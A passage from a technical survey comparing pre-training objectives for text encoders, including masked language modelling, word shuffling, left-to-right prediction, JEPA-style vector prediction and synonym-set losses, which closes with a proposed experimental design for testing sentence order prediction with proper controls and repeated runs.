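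| Target | GLUE average | MNLI | CoLA | RTE | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First character | 77.8 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.0 | 86.1 |
| First 2 | 78.4 | 81.1 | 51.1 | 60.6 | 86.8 |
| First 3 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 87.6 |
| First 4 | 79.0 | 82.0 | 54.2 | 57.3 | 87.9 |
| First 9 | 78.9 | 81.6 | 53.0 | 58.2 | 87.4 |
| Whole token (MLM) | 80.8 | 82.3 | 58.0 | 64.8 | 88.1 |

Scores rise with each added character up to about the fourth, where the model chooses among some 20,000 classes. The text, masking and network are the same in every row, so this is evidence against the view that the objective matters little.

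The jump from nine characters to the whole token is harder to explain. Nine characters come close to identifying most tokens, yet MLM's average score is 1.9 points higher. About three quarters of that gap comes from CoLA and RTE, two small datasets with noisy scores. Yamaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times but pre-trained it only once, as they acknowledge. The steady rise on MNLI and SQuAD is better evidence than the gap in the average.

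### Training on shuffled sentences

Researchers can also test what MLM teaches by keeping the target and damaging the text. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after moving every word in every sentence to a new position, so that *She came home soaked* might become *home She soaked came*. The model could still learn which words occur in the same sentence, but hardly anything about their order. They pre-trained models with three different seeds on each version of the text, which few studies in this area have done.

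After fine-tuning on normal text, the shuffled model scored on average only 3.3 points below the ordinary one on the tasks measured by accuracy. These included PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, such as *the train from Leeds to York* and *the train from York to Leeds*.

| Test | Natural order | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|
| *After fine-tuning* | | |
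| MNLI | 86.1 | 82.6 |
| RTE | 73.6 | 68.5 |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 89.7 |
| *SentEval probes, last layer* | | |
| Tense of the main verb | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Number of the object | 75.9 | 83.4 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 81.8 | 58.4 |
| Two clauses swapped | 70.9 | 57.0 |
| *No trained classifier* | | |
| Verb agreement with a distracting noun | 91.2 | 59.0 |

The PAWS result is surprising because telling those two trains apart requires word order. But the fine-tuning examples are in normal order, and the shuffled model seems to have learned what it needed from them. A RoBERTa with no position information, which can't learn order at any stage, scored 57.2 on PAWS. When Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning examples, scores on PAWS, RTE and CoLA dropped noticeably.

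The probes divide along similar lines. Accuracy on tense and number survives shuffling, so a classifier can get them from the words alone, but accuracy on the two inversion probes collapses. The inversion probes depend on structure more than the other SentEval tasks do, and Alajrami and Aletras's character-code model did respectably on them, scoring 82.7 and 68.5. It had evidently learned a fair amount about word order from its odd labels.

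The last row of the table reports a test that involves no extra training. The researchers masked a verb, as in *The umbrellas by the door ____ wet*, and checked whether the model gave *are* a higher probability than *is*. The nearest noun is singular, so the model has to identify the real subject. The shuffled model was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the drop may come from unfamiliar input, since this model's training data contained no sentences in normal order. Even so, testing the pre-trained model directly reveals an obvious failure that fine-tuning had hidden.

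Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that the shuffling had been incomplete. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the software cut rare ones into pieces, so the pieces stayed together and in order, and the models could still learn some information about neighbouring positions. A linear classifier using the shuffled model's vectors could identify which of two words came first in a normal sentence 71.8% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the ordinary model and 50.2% for the model without position information.

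They also fine-tuned the models on harder tasks. Shuffling lowered the score from 73.5 to 61.1 on ReCoRD, where the model fills a gap in a statement about a passage, and from 62.9 to 55.7 on WinoGrande, where it must identify who or what a pronoun refers to. On the older Winograd schemas, which test the same thing, the shuffled model (62.9) did no better than the one without positions (63.1). But on COPA and the reading test MultiRC, the shuffled model lost less than two points on average.

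Destroying nearly all word order substantially changes what a model can learn about sentences, yet it lowered scores on GLUE-style tasks by only about 3 points after fine-tuning. A gap of 3 or 4 points between MLM and a spelling-based target could therefore accompany either a large or a small difference in what the models learn, and neither GLUE scores nor most of the SentEval probes show which.

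### Left-to-right prediction before MLM

Large language models such as GPT learn by predicting each token from those before it:

$$L_{\text{LTR}}=-\sum_{t}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

In left-to-right prediction, every token contributes to the loss, while MLM learns only from the hidden ones. The drawback is that a token's vector can't contain anything about later words. In the example passage, the vector for *umbrella* couldn't reflect the rain.

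Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, compared masked and left-to-right language modeling on a much larger scale than the earlier studies. They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters and did over 15,000 fine-tuning runs. They trained most of the main models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, in the same order. All models could attend in both directions during fine-tuning. Classification used the average over tokens, which avoids the problem with [CLS].

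The table shows the models with 610 million parameters, trained for 42,000 steps with 40% of tokens masked in the MLM phase. Each column is an average over three datasets.

| Pre-training | Classification | Named entities | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLM only | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 10,000 steps left-to-right, then 32,000 MLM | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 21,000 steps of each | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
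| Left-to-right only | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Left-to-right training alone was clearly worse than masked language modeling (MLM) alone, except at finding names. Models trained left-to-right for the first quarter of their steps and with MLM for the rest beat MLM alone on every measure. The researchers think the left-to-right phase is efficient. After 5,000 steps, the left-to-right model led the MLM model on classification by 78.6 to 72.5, and the MLM model overtook it only later.

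The left-to-right model's huge deficit in question answering overstates what it lacked. During fine-tuning, which lasted at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples, the model also had to learn to use words to the right. Its score of 0.4 on ReCoRD seems to reflect a failure to adapt more than a lack of understanding.

The gain from combining the objectives is less secure than it looks in the table. With 20% of tokens masked, MLM alone reached 87.6 on classification and 65.0 on question answering. That removes about two thirds of the gain on classification and almost half of the gain on question answering, though retrieval fell to 77.0. At both 610 million and 1 billion parameters, the model with 30% masking did worse on classification than those with 20% and 40%. There's no obvious reason for this, and each setting had only one run, so variation between pre-training runs may explain it.

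A second experiment also supports the combination. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues took the finished MLM and left-to-right models and trained both for 22,000 more steps with MLM. The model that started left-to-right then scored higher on classification (88.4 against 87.5) and named entities (92.7 against 92.1), the same on retrieval, and a point lower on question answering. This reproduced the earlier benefit for classification but not for question answering.

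### Encoders and decoders for sentence vectors

Those scores all come from fine-tuning, so they leave open which objective gives better sentence vectors. Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) addressed this question in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* Many of the best systems for turning sentences into vectors now start from decoders, the left-to-right models behind chatbots. But those decoders were also trained on vastly more text than any encoder, so their success doesn't show that left-to-right training is better.

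To separate the two, Okada and colleagues trained models from scratch in English and in Japanese, using MLM for encoders and left-to-right prediction for decoders. The encoder and decoder in each pair had the same tokenizer, training text and number of parameters outside the word vectors. Models with half a billion parameters trained on about 10 billion tokens, and those with 1 billion trained on about 20 billion. Each comparison also included a published decoder already trained on about 10 trillion tokens.

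All the models then went through the same two rounds of contrastive training on matching texts. From this point on, the decoders could attend in both directions. Each sentence vector was the average of its token vectors. The scores are averages over five kinds of task, including retrieval, similarity and clustering.

| Language and size | Encoder, from scratch | Decoder, from scratch | Decoder, 10 trillion tokens |
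|---|---|---|---|
| English, 0.5 billion | 53.7 | 52.1 | 56.5 |
| English, 1 billion | 54.8 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Japanese, 0.5 billion | 62.1 | 57.1 | 62.8 |
| Japanese, 1 billion | 63.5 | 61.5 | 66.4 |

The encoder won all four comparisons when training was equal, but lost all four to a decoder with 500 to 1,000 times as much pre-training. Even then, the smaller Japanese encoder was better at retrieval, by 61.1 to 55.5. The amount of pre-training can evidently matter more than the objective, but the study has no encoder trained on 10 trillion tokens, so its results don't establish which objective would win at that scale. In the smaller English models, the encoder's lead shrank from 2.1 points after a quarter of the first training stage to 1.5 at the end, so the lead might not last with more training.

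Scores also depend on more than the amount of training text. A published decoder trained on about 100 billion tokens scored roughly 57.7 in English, and another trained on 18 trillion scored 57.2. The two differ in architecture and in the kind of training text, and Okada and colleagues suspect that the quality of the text matters.

The models in each matched pair also differ in more than their objective. The encoders follow ModernBERT, in which most layers attend only to nearby tokens, and the decoders follow Llama. Two other decoder designs also scored below the encoder, by 1.0 and 1.9 points, so the result doesn't depend on Llama in particular. Another difference is that the decoders had no MLM phase between left-to-right prediction and contrastive training. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' results suggest that one would have helped, but Okada and colleagues left it out because it would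 have given the decoders extra training.

They also fine-tuned the models before the contrastive stage, and report that the models rank in the same order on sentence-level tasks, such as inference and similarity, as they do when their final vectors are compared, but not on finding an answer in a passage. Only the Japanese results show that exception. In English, the three models rank in the same order on question answering as on all the other evaluations.

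Their most revealing measurement tracked the larger published decoder during contrastive training. At the start, the cosines between its English sentence vectors had a correlation of 0.39 with human similarity ratings on STS-B. After a hundred steps, the correlation was 0.84. A model can hardly learn what sentences mean in a hundred steps, so most of the relevant information must have been in the decoder already, in a form that a plain cosine couldn't detect.

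## Predicting representations instead of words

Joint embedding prediction trains a model to predict vectors, whereas most of the objectives so far train it to predict a word or a label, or to choose between passages. The model is given part of a text and predicts the vectors that a second network, which is given the whole text, computes for the rest. Yann LeCun proposed this approach in 2022 as the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, and researchers have used it successfully for images, video and audio.

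In *Predict and Reconstruct*, Boukhari (2026) trained a small text encoder with both masked language modelling (MLM) and a JEPA loss. Its probe accuracy was close to that of an encoder trained with MLM alone, but its sentence vectors were more spread out and carried less information about individual words. Boukhari takes this as support for LeCun's view that predicting vectors leads to more abstract representations. The support is weak because both models are poor and distances between vectors are an unreliable guide to what the vectors contain.

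### The case against word targets

Suppose the masked word in *She came home soaked* is *soaked*, and a model gives a probability of 0.25 each to *soaked* and *drenched*. Its loss is 1.39. Moving the 0.25 from *drenched* to *soaked* would lower the loss to 0.69, although the two words mean nearly the same. MLM therefore rewards a model for learning which of two synonyms a writer is likely to use. LeCun argues that reconstructing every detail of an input wastes capacity in this way, and Logeswaran and Lee objected similarly to Skip-Thoughts. If the target is instead a vector, and the second network gives *soaked* and *drenched* similar vectors, a model can predict either vector and be nearly right.

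But MLM also gives a model some reason to learn about meaning, since contexts that call for the same words get similar vectors. And vector prediction has a problem of its own, which Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, trace to ambiguity. Without the rest of the passage, *She came home ____* could end with *late*, *alone* or *soaked*. An MLM model can give each word its own probability. A model that has to name a single vector, and pays for the squared error, does best by predicting the average:

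$$\hat{z}=\sum_{s}p(s\mid x)\,z_s$$

Here $z_s$ is the target vector if the missing text is $s$. The average of the vectors for *late*, *alone* and *soaked* may not represent anything in particular. The encoder can also reduce the error by making the three vectors more alike. In the extreme case, called collapse, it gives every text the same vector, which brings the loss to zero but makes the encoder useless.

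Dinh and Vo trained a text encoder on vector prediction alone, using 3 million sentences, and compared it with a BERT trained on the same text. They froze both models and tested them over five runs. The JEPA model scored 50.0% on judging film reviews and 33.3% on a three-way entailment test, both no better than guessing. BERT scored 81.9% and 59.7%.

Their explanation is only partly convincing. A related method, BYOL, trains a model to match the vectors of two altered copies of a sentence. On film reviews, it fell to 50.2% when the copies were altered by masking words but reached 61.8% when words were swapped for other plausible ones, which is consistent with missing words causing the trouble. However, two methods with explicit penalties against collapse did slightly better with masking than with swapped words, so ambiguity doesn't always ruin a model.

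Some text encoders learn by predicting vectors. The earlier model data2vec predicted a slowly updated teacher's vectors and got competitive results on language, according to *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025). *Pantagruel* (2026) trains French text and speech encoders in much the same way, using targets averaged over the teacher's last few layers. Dinh and Vo discuss data2vec but didn't test it, so it's unclear what protects data2vec from collapse.

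### Boukhari's hybrid

Boukhari kept MLM as a second loss. This should discourage collapse, because an encoder that gave every text the same vector couldn't predict words. Both models trained for three passes over text from English Wikipedia, in inputs of up to 512 tokens. For the hybrid, each training step has three parts:

1. The encoder reads 65–85% of the positions. A six-layer predictor then estimates the vectors at two hidden blocks, each covering 10–25% of the input. In a full input a block has between 51 and 128 tokens, which is often several sentences.
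2. A target encoder reads the unaltered text and supplies the correct vectors. It gets no gradient. Its weights $\bar\theta$ instead follow those of the main encoder, $\theta$, through $\bar\theta\leftarrow m\bar\theta+(1-m)\theta$. With $m$ at 0.996, the lowest value used, they close 0.4% of the gap at each step, which keeps the targets steady.
3. The main encoder reads the whole input with 15% of the tokens altered, as in BERT, and predicts the original words.

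The JEPA loss is one minus the average cosine between the predicted vectors $\hat h_i$ and the target vectors $h_i$, and a learned number $\lambda$ balances it with MLM:

$$L_{\text{JEPA}}=1-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\cos(\hat h_i,h_i),\qquad L=\lambda L_{\text{JEPA}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{MLM}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

$B$ is the set of hidden positions. There is one target per token, so this objective doesn't train a sentence vector either.

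Learning $\lambda$ sounds like a way to find the best mixture, but the gradient favours whichever loss is smaller:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\lambda(1-\lambda)\left(L_{\text{JEPA}}-L_{\text{MLM}}\right)$$

The JEPA loss can't exceed 2, while guessing at random among BERT's 30,522 tokens gives an MLM loss of 10.3. As long as the MLM loss is larger, training shifts weight away from it, whether or not that helps the encoder. Boukhari notes that $\lambda$ changed slowly, so the shift may have been small. But word prediction had less weight in the hybrid than in the baseline from the start, and this alone could leave less word information in the hybrid's vectors. A model whose second loss had meaningless targets would have been a useful control.

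Boukhari tested the frozen encoders by averaging their token vectors and training a small classifier or, for STS-B, a rescaled cosine.

| Task | Hybrid | MLM only |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (accuracy) | 67.6 | 68.7 |
| MNLI (accuracy) | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| MRPC (F1) | 63.1 | 59.8 |
| STS-B (rank correlation × 100) | 28.1 | 28.3 |

Neither model performs well. Li and colleagues got a correlation of 59 on STS-B from the published BERT without any further training. On MRPC, about two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would give an F1 of about 81, if Boukhari used the usual formula. The hybrid's 3-point lead on MRPC means little. Boukhari also reports only one run of each model, with no error bars. Boukhari calls the differences in geometry consistent, and they recur across five datasets and four read-outs, but all the comparisons involve the same two encoders.

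### How spread out the vectors are

Boukhari's main evidence is a measure called uniformity. It takes random pairs of sentence vectors, scaled to length 1, and computes

$$U=\log\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}\right]$$

$U$ is 0 when all the vectors are identical and becomes more negative as they spread out. With attention pooling, which gives some tokens more weight than others, the hybrid scored −0.448 on SST-2 and the MLM model scored −0.055. Boukhari describes gaps like this as a sevenfold difference.

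To see what the numbers mean, suppose all pairs are equally far apart. For vectors of length 1, $\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$, so

$$U=-4\left(1-\cos(u,v)\right),\qquad \cos(u,v)=1+\frac{U}{4}$$

A score of −0.055 then corresponds to a cosine of 0.99, and −0.448 to one of 0.89. With the plain token average, the hybrid's score of −0.160 corresponds to 0.96. Vectors spread evenly over all directions would have cosines near 0 and a score near −4. Both models' vectors are therefore crowded together, and the hybrid's somewhat less so. (If the distances are unequal, the average cosine can be lower than these figures.)

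Contrastive methods spread vectors out more directly, because they push unrelated texts apart. SimCSE (2021) runs each sentence through the encoder twice, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time. It then trains the two resulting vectors to be similar to each other and different from the vectors of other sentences. DeCLUTR and CONPONO are also contrastive. DeCLUTR's training raised similarity scores far more than linguistic probe scores, so the geometry of the vectors can change a lot without a similarly large change in their content.

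### Distances within a class

Boukhari explains the two models' similar accuracy by a second measure, alignment, which is based on the distance between sentences with the same label. On SST-2 with attention pooling, alignment was 0.001 for the MLM model and 0.20 for the hybrid. Boukhari concludes that MLM forms very tight clusters for each class, which help a linear classifier and make up for MLM's poor uniformity.

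The figures can't mean that. Suppose 0.001 is the average squared distance between two reviews with the same label, as the main text defines it. A uniformity of −0.055 implies an average squared distance of at least 0.0275 over all pairs. About half of the pairs share a label, so pairs with different labels would have to average at least 0.054, more than fifty times as much. Positive and negative reviews would then form two well-separated clusters, and a linear classifier would get nearly every review right, but the MLM model's accuracy with this read-out was 63.5%.

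The formula in the appendix resolves the contradiction. It squares the squared distance, so 0.001 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.03, roughly the same as between any two reviews. All of the MLM model's vectors are close together, rather than forming a tight cluster for each class.

The hybrid's 0.20 is also consistent with that definition, but only if some of its vectors are much farther apart than others. Equal distances would give about 0.05. Suppose the vectors formed two clumps of equal size, so that half of the pairs were identical and the other half had a cosine of 0.69. Uniformity would then be −0.44 and alignment 0.20, close to the reported values. Other arrangements are possible, but sentiment accuracy was only 64.3%, so any such clumps would not correspond well to positive and negative reviews.

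The hybrid's stable rank, the total variance of its vectors divided by the variance along their most variable direction, also suggests a lopsided spread. Stable rank was 1.81 for the hybrid and 4.15 for the MLM model, so a single direction out of 512 accounted for 55% of the hybrid's variance, compared with 24% for MLM. When Boukhari instead took the largest value in each dimension across tokens, the hybrid had the higher stable rank (6.98 against 4.11), and with the plain average the two models tied. So whether the hybrid has a richer geometry depends on the read-out.

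### What the word probe measures

To measure how much information about words the vectors contain, Boukhari trained a classifier to name the most frequent token in each sentence. On SST-2 with attention pooling, the classifier's accuracy was 0.663 for the hybrid and 0.754 for the MLM model. The hybrid also scored 5 to 6 points lower on the other four datasets. With the plain average, the gap on SST-2 shrank to about 1.5 points.

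The most frequent token is an odd choice because it usually has little to do with a sentence's content. In the passage about Mara it is the full stop, which occurs three times while every other token occurs once. In longer sentences it is often *the* or a comma. A model could do badly on this probe and still distinguish *soaked* from *drenched*, so the result is weak evidence that the hybrid dropped surface wording in favour of meaning.

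Boukhari also subtracts the word probe's accuracy from the accuracy of a probe for the task's own labels, and treats a higher difference as a better balance between meaning and wording. But the difference can rise because a model loses word information, without any gain in meaning. With attention pooling on MNLI, the difference rose from −0.407 to −0.359 while accuracy on the entailment labels went from 0.333 to 0.326, both about chance for three labels.

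The hybrid's best result is on STS-B, where a second evaluation with the token average gave a correlation of 0.284, against 0.224 for MLM. The main evaluation showed no difference with the same read-out, and the hybrid did slightly worse than MLM with the attention and maximum read-outs. Repeating the pre-training would show whether the gain is real.

### Distant vectors with the same content

Even a reliable difference in geometry wouldn't establish a difference in meaning. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared several vectors for the same sentence, including the [CLS] vector and the token average. In ELECTRA these two are almost at right angles, with cosines near 0, which might suggest that they contain different information.

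Nastase and Merlo tested this with about 4,000 sentences built from 14 patterns of noun, verb and prepositional phrases. They trained a small network to compress a sentence's vector to five numbers and use them to identify another sentence with the same pattern among eight candidates. The network had an F1 score of 0.997 when trained and tested on averages of ELECTRA's token vectors, and 0.999 when then tested on [CLS] vectors without retraining. Both kinds of vector evidently encode phrase structure in much the same way.

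RoBERTa showed the opposite pattern. Its token average and [CLS] vector were close by cosine similarity, but on a set of semantic tasks the token average scored 0.468 and the [CLS] vector 0.386. ELECTRA's scores were 0.474 and 0.460.

Cosines can mislead because a large vector shared by all sentences pushes every cosine towards 1, as discussed for the FastSent variant. A linear classifier can correct for the shared vector by changing its constant term, so training that shrank this vector would improve uniformity without adding any information about sentences. Boukhari's hybrid may have done little more than this. Subtracting each model's average vector before measuring uniformity would be an easy way to check.

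The structure test shows that two vectors can have a low cosine similarity and still carry nearly identical information. But it used artificial sentences and concerned syntax, so it doesn't establish that ELECTRA's two vectors carry the same information about meaning.

### Two versions of the same content

In Boukhari's hybrid the model predicts vectors for missing text. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, avoided much of the ambiguity by using pairs of texts that express the same thing, such as a description of a search pattern and the code for it. Their models are left-to-right language models, and the loss is

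$$L=L_{\text{next token}}+\lambda\,d\left(\text{Pred}(\text{Enc}(\text{text})),\text{Enc}(\text{code})\right)$$

The encoding is the final hidden state of the last token. The same model makes the prediction by processing a few special tokens added after the text. The distance $d$ is based on cosine similarity. An attention mask prevents the tokens in each version from attending to those in the other.

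Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to write search patterns from descriptions, using five random seeds. Adding the JEPA loss raised accuracy from 57.3% to 71.5%. When they trained the same network from random weights on this dataset, the loss raised accuracy from 54.4% to 60.6%. They used the same training pairs with and without the loss, so the improvement can't come from extra data. Training with the loss takes about twice as much computation, although accuracy remained high when the researchers skipped it in three quarters of the batches.

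Gains were much smaller on other tasks. A Qwen model went from 44.3% to 45.0% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and Llama went from 20.1% to 21.6% on factual questions. Huang and colleagues chose the learning rate that suited the baseline, then searched 20 combinations of settings for the JEPA loss. That search could explain part of a one-point gain, but probably not a 14-point gain.

These scores measure task performance, and most come from fine-tuning. One experiment is closer to a test of pre-training. The team pre-trained a model on groups of five paraphrases, using each to predict the vector of the next, and then fine-tuned it on film and restaurant reviews without the JEPA loss. It classified sentiment significantly better than a model pre-trained without that loss. The benefit of the JEPA loss therefore lasted through fine-tuning, though sentiment is a narrow test of sentence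 meaning.

The word-prediction loss remains essential. Dinh and Vo report that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments accuracy fell to zero when they removed it.

*DLLM-JEPA* adds a similar loss to language models that generate text by filling in masked words, which brings it closer to Boukhari's setting. It creates two versions of a single text by masking it differently, so it needs no paired texts. In stable settings, it gained 1.8 points on GSM8K. Dinh and Vo report that the spread of its sentence vectors hardly changed from the original model's. Since Boukhari found a change in geometry with no clear gain in accuracy, this result is another reason not to treat either one as a sign of the other.

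Few other text encoders from 2026 use such a loss. *BERT-JEPA* (2026) starts from a multilingual RoBERTa, continues MLM training and also trains the [CLS] vectors to be similar across languages. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) improved on LLM-JEPA in *ER-JEPA* by replaying stored training pairs, but both methods were used in models that generate text. Most developers still make sentence vectors the way Okada and colleagues describe. They pre-train a model on words, pool its token vectors and then train it contrastively.

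### Sets of equivalent words

A model can also learn to accept synonyms while still predicting words. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, replaced the single correct word with a set $T^{*}$ of words that fit the same context and mean roughly the same:

$$L_{\text{concept}}=-\log\sum_{t\in T^{*}}p(t\mid x)$$

If *soaked* and *drenched* each have a probability of 0.25, the loss is now 0.69, and moving probability from one to the other doesn't change it. Like Alajrami and Aletras's character codes, this is a coarser version of word prediction, but it groups words by meaning instead of spelling.

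Zhang and colleagues briefly trained nine existing left-to-right models further on 8,000 texts. For each noun, verb and adjective, they took the model's 100 most likely words and kept up to ten whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with the original word's vector. In a second version, the synonyms came from a chatbot variant of the same model. The researchers repeated the training with three seeds and included several controls, including ordinary next-word training on the same text and training with random word sets of the same size.

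The table gives the average correlation with human similarity ratings (× 100) on nine datasets for three of the models. These results are for the synonyms chosen by cosine.

| Model | Before training | Next-word training | Synonym sets | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 53.3 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 46.8 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 42.5 | 44.2 | 48.5 | 18.9 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 48.6 | 49.0 | 50.4 | 41.7 |

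Training on synonym sets beat next-word training in all nine models, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. Two controls, swapping synonyms into the training text and giving content words more weight in the ordinary loss, also did worse on similarity than synonym sets. This is much better evidence than Boukhari's that making the training target less dependent on exact wording brings vectors closer to human judgements of meaning. However, the effect is usually small, and the models did not improve on commonsense questions.

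The training probably rearranged what the models already knew rather than teaching them many new synonyms. In the first version, the models' own vectors determined which words counted as equivalent, and applying the new loss to just one word per text worked about as well as applying it to all the nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Further training also erased the advantage. Zhang and colleagues gave all the versions the same SimCSE-style contrastive training on 50,000 labelled examples of entailment and contradiction. The versions of each model in the table then scored within 0.9 points of one another. The Qwen model trained on random sets rose from 18.9 to 79.9, while the one trained on real synonyms scored 79.8. The model trained on random sets may have learned some of what it lacked from the labelled examples, but its low similarity score clearly had not prevented it from improving quickly.

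## How to test whether a pre-training change alters understanding

None of the experiments with next sentence prediction (NSP), sentence order prediction (SOP) or CONPONO isolated the new loss, repeated the pre-training often enough and also tested more than fine-tuned scores. The design below would do all three to find out whether SOP changes what a model of BERT-Base's size represents about sentences. With small changes, it would also suit other sentence-level objectives.

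### Four versions of the training

| Version | Text the model receives | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MLM | Continuous passages | None |
| Format only | Two adjacent segments, swapped half the time | None |
| SOP | The same segments | Were they swapped? |
| Shuffled labels | The same segments | The same question, with random answers |

If SOP beats plain MLM, the cause could be the swapped input rather than the loss. Comparing SOP with the format-only version rules out that explanation, as the split-text model did for NSP. The gain could also come from having any second loss on the [CLS] vector, whatever its labels, perhaps because it trains that vector or adds useful noise. The version with shuffled labels tests this.

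The random labels need some care. With the same kind of head as in NSP, where $u$ is the head's weight vector, $p$ its predicted probability and $y$ the label, the encoder receives the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{\text{CLS}}}=(p-y)\,u$$

Giving each pair one fixed random label is better than drawing a new label each time the pair comes up. With new labels each time, the head can do no better than predict 0.5 for everything, which it achieves by shrinking $u$ towards zero. The gradient then vanishes, and this version becomes equivalent to the format-only one. With fixed labels, the encoder can reduce the loss by memorising pairs if it goes through the text many times, as BERT did. But memorising pairs might do harm, so beating this version alone would not prove much, and SOP should also beat the format-only version.

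All four versions should train on the same documents for the same number of tokens, with the same batch size and number of masked words. The SOP head has about 1,500 weights and the encoder about 110 million, so training on equal tokens also takes nearly equal compute. Some other objectives add much more. LLM-JEPA's loss, for example, roughly doubles the computation, so a fair test of it would need a second plain model that trains for twice as long. The team should also try the same number of learning rates for each version, and choose among them using runs that are excluded from the final comparison.

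### The number of pre-training runs

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the GLUE average between pre-training runs, and $\delta$ the smallest gain worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each version needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. The repeated runs by Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz put $\sigma$ between 0.20 and 0.27 for three recipes, and they cite an estimate of 0.235 for another model, T5. With $\sigma=0.25$, a gain of 0.5 points takes 4 runs per version and a gain of 0.2 points takes 25. The formula treats $\sigma$ as known. A t-test, which estimates it from the runs, needs five or six runs for the larger gain and 26 for the smaller.

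Those figures are for a single comparison, and SOP has to win two. If each comparison has a 90% chance of success, the chance of winning both is at least 80%. That takes about seven runs per version for a 0.5-point gain, or 28 in all. At Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz's speed of six days on four GPUs per model, this comes to about 670 GPU-days. A 0.2-point gain would take over 3,000. (They used P100 chips from 2016, so newer hardware would be much faster.)

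The estimate of $\sigma$ is imprecise. Pooling the three recipes gives 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.38. If $\sigma$ is 0.38, even a single comparison would need about ten runs per version to detect a difference of half a point.

### Why extra fine-tuning runs are no substitute

Pre-training each version once and fine-tuning it many times would be much cheaper, but it would have the same weakness as the comparison of NSP and MLM on HANS. With $m$ pre-trained models and $k$ fine-tuning runs from each, the variance of the average score is

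$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{fine}}^2}{mk}$$

Raising $k$ shrinks only the second term.

In a gender-bias test, for example, Sellam and colleagues took two of the MultiBERTs, their 25 copies of BERT-Base pre-trained with different random seeds, and trained 25 pronoun-resolution systems on each. The bias score averaged 0.37 for one model and 0.57 for the other, a significant difference (p = 0.009). A researcher who had trained the second model with a new objective would have credited the objective with an effect that came from the random seed.

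The problem is worse on tests that differ from the fine-tuning data. Two models fine-tuned on MNLI from the same pre-trained BERT agreed on 93.6% of MNLI examples, while two from different pre-training seeds agreed on 90.1%. On the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, the corresponding figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. Accuracy on those pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pre-training seeds. A range of 20 points over 25 models suggests a standard deviation of about 5, if the scores are roughly normal, and detecting a 5-point effect would take about 16 runs per version. Seven runs might therefore be enough for GLUE but far too few for tests that are more informative about meaning.

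Sellam and colleagues also provide the Multi-Bootstrap, a method for analysing such data. It randomly samples the seeds and the test items, both with replacement, and recalculates the difference between two recipes. After a thousand repetitions, the share of differences below zero is the p-value for an improvement. Sampling both seeds and items matters. In one comparison of two recipes for reducing bias, the p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the items, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

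A design that needs less compute is to continue training every version from the same 25 MultiBERTs. The team can then compare runs that share a starting model, which reduces the variance of the difference between two runs from $2\sigma^2$ to $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between those runs. Sellam and colleagues tested one bias-reduction method this way, with 50,000 further steps per model, and found a clear effect (p = 0.001) although the two sets of scores overlapped. The original training took two million steps, so continuing all four versions from all 25 models for 50,000 steps each would take about as much compute as two and a half full pre-training runs. However, the MultiBERTs were trained with BERT's procedure, including NSP, so this design would test adding SOP late to an existing BERT, which may not have the same effect as training with it from the start.

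### Safeguards for probes

The team would freeze all the models and train probes on their vectors to find out whether the vectors changed. Good targets for the probes are the relation between two sentences whose connective has been deleted, and whether one sentence contradicts another. The probes should not target sentence order, because the sentence-order prediction (SOP) loss trains the model to encode it.

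A probe can do well without much help from the encoder. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) randomized all the weights above the word vectors in ELMo, an older recurrent language model. A probe for parts of speech still reached 95.7%, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. Anyone testing a pre-training change therefore needs an untrained BERT as a baseline, and should judge every probe score by how far it exceeds that baseline.

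Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so *umbrella* might be labelled a verb wherever it occurs. Grammatical information doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

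| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random ones | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
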